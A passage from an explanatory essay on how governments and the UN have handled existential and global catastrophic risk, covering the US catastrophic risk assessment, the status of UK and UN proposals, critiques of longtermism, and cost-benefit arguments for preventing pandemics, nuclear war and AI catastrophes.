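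Member states adopted the Pact at the summit. Russia and Argentina then distanced themselves from its commitments, according to Global Policy Forum's *Global Policy UN Watch* (2024).

Four years after Guterres proposed a response, the United Nations was still working out what one might involve. It had set up an internal task team by April 2025, and by June the team had written a short paper mapping existing mechanisms and proposing definitions. The next step was to consult member states in the last quarter of 2025.

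Losing the Emergency Platform matters less than it sounds, because the Secretary-General can already call people together. In April 2022, Guterres assembled a crisis group on food, energy and finance without one. But he still lacks the rules that the platform would have set in advance, and in a fast pandemic, deciding who takes part and who pays could use up the most important weeks.

States also adopted a Declaration on Future Generations at the summit, as Guterres had asked. The language of existential risk reached the UN by another route. *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (2023), from the UN's disaster risk office, UNDRR, has "Global and Existential Catastrophes" in its subtitle. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance funded its literature review and survey, and its opening pages list Shahar Avin, who had signed the Cambridge centre's evidence to the Lords. It therefore has a documented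 connection to the academic field, which the Pact's provision on shocks does not.

Guterres has since turned to a single risk, AI. Al Jazeera reported that on 23 November 2026 he called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing its risks, with independent oversight. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the framework.

### The American risk assessment

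The GCRMA required a first report by December 2023. The Department of Homeland Security gave the work to a research centre that RAND, a policy research organisation, runs for it. RAND announced the result in its newsletter *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024) on 31 October 2024, ten months after the deadline. According to Pielke's *Global Existential Risks* (2024), the department published the assessment itself. The department did not necessarily adopt the findings, which may not reflect official opinion or policy, according to a standard notice in the document.

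In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) cover six hazards: AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, severe climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. They searched research databases for unclassified studies and summarised them, asking the same questions about each hazard's causes, consequences and evidence. They concluded that human activity had been raising global catastrophic risk and would probably keep raising it over the next decade. Only the risks from asteroids, comets and supervolcanoes looked steady or likely to fall.

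Their summary table names human extinction as a possible result of just two of the six:

- **Asteroids and comets.** An object about 3 km across could wreck the global ecosystem. One that size arrives roughly every 10 million years.
- **Nuclear war.** It could kill hundreds of millions of people directly and billions indirectly, and severe ecological damage could finish off the rest.

The worst outcome the table lists for AI is "human disempowerment". Willis and colleagues expect AI to worsen other dangers, including nuclear war and pandemics, and think it could destabilise governments, economies and infrastructure. They call the likelihood deeply uncertain because it depends on people's decisions about safety, and they found little data or rigorous modelling. This ranking is almost the reverse of Ord's, who thought AI was a hundred times more likely than nuclear war to cause an existential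 catastrophe. The difference is partly due to definitions, since Ord counts permanent disempowerment as existential but the Act doesn't.

Congress had also asked for expert estimates of the total risk over thirty years. Willis and colleagues set out to make estimates for each hazard where these were "reasonably feasible and credible", but their list of tasks doesn't include a combined figure, and neither does their summary. They give two reasons for not concentrating on probabilities. The evidence on several hazards is so thin that they would have little confidence in any estimate, even one from a structured survey of experts, and the six hazards arise in such different ways that ranking them by a single number would hide more than it revealed.

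The assessment's own figures partly justify leaving out a total risk estimate. It puts the chance of a supervolcanic eruption at about one in 15,000 a year, or one in 500 over thirty years. The chance of an impact by a 300-metre asteroid, big enough to devastate a country, is about one in 3,300 over the same period. But the published estimates it cites for a nuclear war this century range from negligible to more than 80%, and at a constant rate 80% would mean 38% over thirty years. A total could therefore be anything from a fraction of 1% to more than a third, before adding AI, and would mostly depend on which nuclear estimate was used. Even so, including that range would have given Congress some information and come closer to what the law requires.

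Neither the annex on feeding and protecting civilians after a catastrophe nor the exercise to test it had been completed when the assessment was published. Willis and colleagues describe their analysis as a foundation for those duties, but it is an awkward fit because they recommend making plans where the evidence is adequate, which rules out much of the planning for AI and engineered pandemics. For response and recovery after an AI catastrophe, their table of options lists only "not applicable", because nobody knows what form such a catastrophe would take. The Act's annex could avoid this problem because it assumes that infrastructure has failed, whatever the cause, and people need food and water whether a solar storm or an AI system has shut down the grid.

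### Where the main proposals stand

The table gives the latest position that the documents above support.

| Proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|
| **United Kingdom** | |
| Chief Risk Officer | Not adopted; a Head of Resilience since 2022 |
| Independent extreme risks institute | Not adopted; expert panels piloted in December 2025 |
| Longer-term and low-probability risks in the NSRA | Adopted in part; horizon of two to five years, with a separate list of chronic risks |
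| Government red team | Adopted in part; first used on emergency capabilities in 2026 |
| One body for all biological threats | Adopted in part; one strategy and a lead minister |
| Tracking of AI progress by government | Adopted in substance through the AI Security Institute |
| **United Nations** | |
| Emergency Platform | Not adopted; states agreed to "consider approaches" |
| Declaration on Future Generations | Adopted in September 2024 |
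| **United States** | |
| Assessment of catastrophic risk | Carried out in part, ten months late; no combined thirty-year figure in the summary |
| Annex and exercise | Still to come in October 2024 |

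## What do critics say about existential risk in policy?

Some critics would welcome how little governments have adopted, because they doubt that a small group of scholars should shape policy for everybody else or fear what a state might do in the name of saving humanity. Officials complain, more practically, that the idea of existential risk is hard to use.

### Whose values?

Cremer and Kemp (2024) want more research on human extinction, but their *Democratising Risk* is the fullest attack on the field's legitimacy. They argue that a single school of thought, which they call the techno-utopian approach, has dominated the subject since Bostrom's early papers. It combines total utilitarianism, which aims for the greatest total well-being in the universe; transhumanism, which sees value in people becoming something more than present-day humans; and strong longtermism, which holds that some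 decisions should depend mainly on their effects in the far future.

These values shape the definition of existential catastrophe in Bostrom's 2013 paper, which includes any future in which humanity never reaches "technological maturity", roughly the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. A billion years of fair and sustainable life without major new technology would therefore belong in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war next year. Cremer and Kemp expect most people to reject that. Their evidence about public opinion is thin, as they admit, but they show that the premises are unusual. Fewer than a quarter of philosophers in one survey accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism, and 90% of respondents to a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association were men.

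Avital Balwit, a researcher at Bostrom's institute, answered a similar charge in *Response to Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’*. Balwit points out that Ord's definition mentions only the destruction of humanity's potential and leaves open what that potential is. Ord wants humanity to make itself safe first and then hold a "Long Reflection" on what to do with its future. If people decided to stay on Earth and remain human, they would have chosen one use of their potential without destroying it.

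Cremer and Kemp think this gets the order wrong, because nobody can tell which risks threaten our potential without some idea of what that potential is. Values therefore come in before the reflection starts. They seem right about dictatorship and stagnation, but the point matters much less for extinction, which they accept most people would agree to avoid.

They therefore recommend studying the risk of extinction separately from the question of what makes a future good. Congress more or less did this when it defined existential risk as extinction alone. The British definition in Future Proof is more open to their criticism because it keeps the word "potential", but few of the report's requests depend on that word. For example, people can want companies to screen orders for dangerous DNA without having an opinion about settling other planets.

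Values make more difference to AI policy. Cremer and Kemp complain that Ord's book recommended research into safe human-level AI instead of delaying or stopping its development, and that Future Proof repeated the advice to British ministers. They suspect the advice rests on a belief that nobody can stop a technology once it becomes possible. They cite weather modification as a counterexample. The United States used it in the Vietnam War to lengthen the monsoon and disrupt enemy supplies, but a 1976 convention banned hostile uses, and research seems to have dwindled.

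The complaint about Future Proof is mostly fair, because none of its costed proposals would slow AI down. Weather modification is a weak precedent for a ban, though, because states gave up very little by abandoning it. AI could bring far more money and military advantage, so a ban would be much harder to agree and enforce.

Cremer and Kemp use "response risk" to mean the danger that a remedy will itself do harm. To guard against it, they propose putting the field's recommendations to citizens' assemblies and a wider public before governments act on them. So far, politicians and diplomats have provided a rougher check by rejecting or weakening the strongest proposals.

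### Longtermism at the United Nations

Émile Torres, a philosopher who once defended longtermism in a book, calls it quite possibly "the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today" in *Against longtermism*. Torres worries that people who put humanity's potential above everything else will accept terrible harm to people who actually exist.

Torres sets out the arithmetic behind this fear in Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill suppose that 100 trillion people are still to come. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or one part in 100 million, would then save a million lives in expectation. If future lives count as much as present ones, a government should value that reduction as much as rescuing a million living people. Bostrom imagines much larger future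 populations, made up mostly of people living in computer simulations, and with those numbers the same reduction would outweigh the lives of everyone on Earth.

Balwit replies that longtermism doesn't need the simulations, because trillions of people could still be born even if humanity stayed on Earth and lasted only as long as an average mammal species. This answers the complaint about science fiction, but trillions of future people would still far outweigh the eight billion alive today in the longtermist calculation.

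Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom and Ord, offers a better defence in Farsight's *Treacherous Utopia*. He treats such sums mainly as an academic exercise, and would divide effort between present and future because either side might have the wrong moral theory. He also wants critics to judge longtermists by what they propose and do. Torres points to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who argued that states should be willing to bomb data centres in countries that defy a ban on advanced AI, even at the risk of nuclear war. But Yudkowsky expects such AI to kill everyone, which explains why he would consider extreme measures even without a theory about distant generations. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* makes the related criticism that Torres treats people who hold one of these beliefs as if they held them all.

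Torres criticizes longtermism in general, while Carnegie Council's *Long-termism* directs a similar objection at the UN, saying that longtermism runs "like a red thread" through Our Common Agenda. It describes the philosophy as well-intentioned but says it could be a Trojan horse for a few vested interests. Billionaires who are racing to build advanced AI also fund institutes that study its distant dangers, while research on AI's current harms struggles to find funding.

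Cremer and Kemp list a $10 million gift from Elon Musk that started one such institute, and more than $14 million in grants to the Future of Humanity Institute from a foundation set up by a Facebook co-founder and his wife. This funding does not show that donors influenced Guterres's report. UN officials also pointed Lynch to hundreds of General Assembly resolutions that express concern for people in the future. Guterres based his case on a social contract anchored in human rights and on what each generation owes the next, neither of which requires maximising the number of happy people.

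The size of the population he had in mind matters even more. If we apply Greaves and MacAskill's calculation to the 10.9 billion people due to be born this century, the same reduction in risk saves about 109 of them instead of a million. A future population of that size deserves a good deal of weight, but it can't outweigh everyone now alive. Torres accepts this kind of concern for future people. They told Farsight that long-term thinking is possible without any plan to fill space with digital beings, and their slogan is "Care about the long term" but "don't be a longtermist".

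Governments had more ordinary objections. According to Lynch, the United States and other members of the Security Council effectively blocked the plan to turn the Trusteeship Council into a forum for future generations because they did not want to reopen the Charter. Some poorer countries suspected a gimmick that would distract from rich countries' failure to pay for climate action and development. Richard Gowan of the International Crisis Group doubted that most diplomats had changed how they think. If he is right, the critics have overestimated longtermism's influence on the UN.

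### Prevention without longtermism

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, are sympathetic to longtermism but agree with its critics that it would require more sacrifice than voters in a democracy would accept. If it would be an overwhelming moral loss for future generations never to exist, then even a slight reduction in the risk of extinction justifies almost any sacrifice by the living. A government that believed this might cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies whose residents trained to rebuild civilisation, and voters would remove it from office.

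Governments can do without the argument, according to Shulman and Thornley, because a disaster that kills billions of living people is bad enough. They make the case with the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies already use for road safety and pollution:

1. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. For the next century, they take Ord's estimates of 10% for existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for the same from engineered pandemics, and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the total risk is 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 17%. At a constant rate, this is about 1.85% a decade.
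2. They assume that a programme costing under $400 billion would lower the risk over the next decade by 0.1 percentage points. It would include vaccines, better protective equipment, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety.
3. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so each American's chance of dying in one falls by about 0.055 points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
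4. The lowest value that the Department of Transportation puts on a life is $7 million, which makes the benefit $1.27 trillion. Discounted at 7% a year for ten years, it is still worth $646 billion.

About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive, so the programme passes a cost-benefit test even if the test gives later generations no weight. It also passes at twice the discount rate that Future Proof asked the Treasury to lower. Lowering the rate may be a good idea for other reasons, but the case for preventing disasters in the next ten years doesn't depend on it.

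The weak point is the assumption that the programme would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a huge number of worlds that match what we know about ours, and they judge that the programme would avert a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. They think 0.5 points is more realistic. On their cautious assumptions the programme breaks even at about 0.06 points, which leaves some room for error. But the plausibility of all these figures depends on how large the risk is. A cut of 0.1 points removes about a twentieth of a 1.85% risk, which sounds achievable. If the true risk is ten times smaller, the same cut would have to remove more than half of it. Their argument therefore works only if Ord's estimates are roughly right, and Cremer and Kemp distrust those estimates because they are personal judgements.

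Shulman and Thornley's calculation for pandemics avoids the problem. One estimate puts the cost of Covid to the United States at $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year. The world has had about one pandemic that bad in a century, which suggests a yearly chance of 1%, so the programme would have to prevent a fifth of them. Shulman and Thornley expect their pandemic measures to reduce the risk by at least that much and to cost less than $32 billion a year. This argument is much firmer because it starts from something that has happened, but it doesn't help justify spending on AI risk.

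The same method works for Future Proof, whose measures would cost £53.4 million a year. Covid added £339 billion to British government borrowing, so the measures would break even if they lowered the yearly chance of such a loss by about 0.016 percentage points. If a Covid-sized pandemic happened once a century, they would need to prevent about one in 63 such pandemics.

This calculation is only an illustration. It includes the cost of a large pool of AI computing power that might not prevent any pandemics, and nobody has measured how much the measures would reduce the risk. A sceptical minister can still use it to ask whether better plans and clearer responsibility could stop one pandemic in 63, which is easier to argue about than the survival of the species.

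Shulman and Thornley also claim that a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a fully longtermist one. The best measures would pass a cost-benefit test, and further measures would achieve less because they overlap with those already in place. Suppose an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of infecting more than 1,000 people, and an outbreak of that size has a 10% chance of ending in existential catastrophe. The total risk is 1%. Safer research that halves the chance of an outbreak reduces the total risk by half a percentage point. If early detection has already halved the chance that an outbreak ends in catastrophe, the same research reduces the total risk by only a quarter of a point.

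That leaves projects such as refuges, which would save few living people but might allow survivors to rebuild. Shulman and Thornley think longtermists may persuade the public to pay for these. If Americans were willing to give $5 a year each, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year. But they think longtermists should not lobby for more than the public is willing to fund, even in private, partly so that other people have no reason to fear them. This bargain is honourable, but outsiders would struggle to check whether longtermists kept it.

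### Can officials use the idea?

*Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (Nathan and Hyams, 2021) reports on 16 interviews with people who work on AI and biotechnology policy about their views on catastrophic risk. The interviews took place between late 2019 and 2020 and lasted 30 to 80 minutes each. The interviewees included civil servants from Britain, the U.S. Congress, the UN and the European Commission, as well as people in companies and campaign groups. Nathan and Hyams started with contacts they trusted and asked for introductions to others. This gave them access to senior people but not a representative sample, and they do not generalise from it to all policymakers.

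They sorted what they heard into four themes. The first was scepticism about existing arrangements, which interviewees thought would change only after a disaster. In late 2019, one government adviser predicted that the world would take pandemic preparation seriously only after something happened, as the United States did with terrorism after September 2001. The second, realism, covered pressures that keep things as they are, such as rivalry between states, short budgets and lack of time. One interviewee compared lawmakers to single parents with three jobs.

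Interviewees were more hopeful about the third theme, influence. They thought individuals could achieve a lot by choosing the right words before politicians had taken sides. The fourth theme was governance outside government, through funders, professional standards and the habits of scientists. New public bodies to represent future generations, like the envoy Guterres proposed, did not come up naturally in the interviews.

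The interviewees disagreed about the language of catastrophic risk. One thought it scared senior leaders and suggested "tail end risk mitigation" instead. Another hoped that within a few years people could mention existential risk to a general without looking like a "doomsday prepper". Nathan and Hyams suspect that familiar terms work better inside government, while dramatic ones may help win over the public. Clear definitions also help. One interviewee described health officials who ask a finance ministry for money for "preparedness" when nobody can say exactly what the word covers. The GCRMA at least gives American officials definitions they can cite.

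One interviewee's story about influence should worry anyone who shares Cremer and Kemp's concerns. The interviewee persuaded a senior aide to a member of Congress that part of the subject deserved more attention, and helped the aide change a few words in a directive, which sent a significant amount of money to ethics research. By the interviewee's account, the member neither cared about the issue nor understood it. The money may have been well spent, but few voters would see this as their representative's decision.

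In *Global existential risks* (2023), Policy Horizons Canada, the Canadian government's foresight centre, asks how a government should divide limited attention and money among threats that differ in likelihood and may arrive tomorrow or centuries from now. The paper, which does not necessarily represent the government's views, reports the argument that most existential risks are too unlikely or distant to deserve much money. It also reports the warning that neglecting present problems will weaken the institutions needed to deal with later ones. It rejects all-or-nothing answers but does not propose a rule for dividing the budget.

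Cost-benefit analysis offers one rule, but official rankings of risk make it hard to apply. They usually place each danger on a grid of likelihood and impact. Officials can count past floods, but for unprecedented disasters Shulman and Thornley have to rely on near misses, trends and extrapolation from smaller events. The resulting estimates vary widely. One estimate they cite puts the chance of a nuclear war between the United States and Russia, arising from a crisis like the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, at 0.02% to 0.5% a year. Over five years, that is 0.1% to 2.5%, a range wide enough to move the risk from one part of a grid to another. Surveys of experts don't remove this uncertainty either, since AI researchers in one survey gave very different answers when the questions changed slightly.

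The grid's severity scale has a top category, so a disaster that just reaches it gets the same score as one a thousand times worse. An official who enters a single figure for likelihood also makes a guess look like a measurement. For example, Cremer and Kemp point out that journalists repeatedly report Ord's estimate of one in six as the chance of extinction, when it also covers other kinds of existential catastrophe.

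A better approach for these risks is to ask how much a measure would have to reduce the risk to justify its cost, as in the pandemic example, and whether experts with different estimates all think that reduction is achievable. They can often agree on this even if they disagree about the probability of a catastrophe. The method won't rank AI against floods, but ministers don't always need a ranking to decide whether to fund a programme.

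### Who gets to protect humanity?

Britain and the United States both classify these risks as security issues. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) think that classifying them this way could itself have consequences. They draw on securitisation theory, which studies how leaders present something as a threat to survival and so win acceptance for measures people would normally refuse.

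Hobson and Corry's essay responds to *Existential security* (Sears 2020), which proposed that security policy should protect humankind instead of the nation. They see two dangers in this. Treating humanity as a single group hides how much more of the risk some people create than others, and how much more exposed to it some people are. It also leaves open who speaks for humanity, and they expect that the states and officials who are already powerful will do so. Moving from threats to risks creates a further problem. A threat such as an approaching army eventually goes away, but the possibility of a future disaster never does, so emergency measures against it could last indefinitely.

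The example these critics fear most comes from a 2019 paper in which Bostrom considered a world where some future invention lets almost anyone destroy civilisation. He suggested that preventing this might take constant surveillance of everyone on Earth, perhaps through a wearable tag with cameras and microphones. Cremer and Kemp warn that an aspiring autocrat could put such ideas to use. The critics also have a real precedent in nuclear weapons, which in the United States led to far greater official secrecy and gave the President alone the power to launch a war that could kill tens of millions.

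The best reply is that longtermists have strong reasons of their own to oppose tyranny. Sandberg lists stable totalitarianism beside extinction among the things he wants to prevent, and Ord's definition covers permanent dictatorship. Sears's proposed means of protection include mutual restraint between states and greater resilience, as well as force. Hobson and Corry credit Sears with stating assumptions that others had left implicit, and they present the abuse of power as a danger, not as something already under way.

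None of the three documents proposes anything close to the surveillance Bostrom described. Even the Emergency Platform, their closest proposal to an emergency power, would only have convened people.

Secrecy is the more immediate problem, because the GCRMA became law without the bill's requirements for a public strategy and an unclassified risk report. Some details of how a country would cope with a ruined power grid should stay secret, since an enemy could use them. But most of the planning, such as how to feed people after a supervolcano erupts, would be of little use to an enemy, and the people who would have to follow the plan have a good claim to read it.
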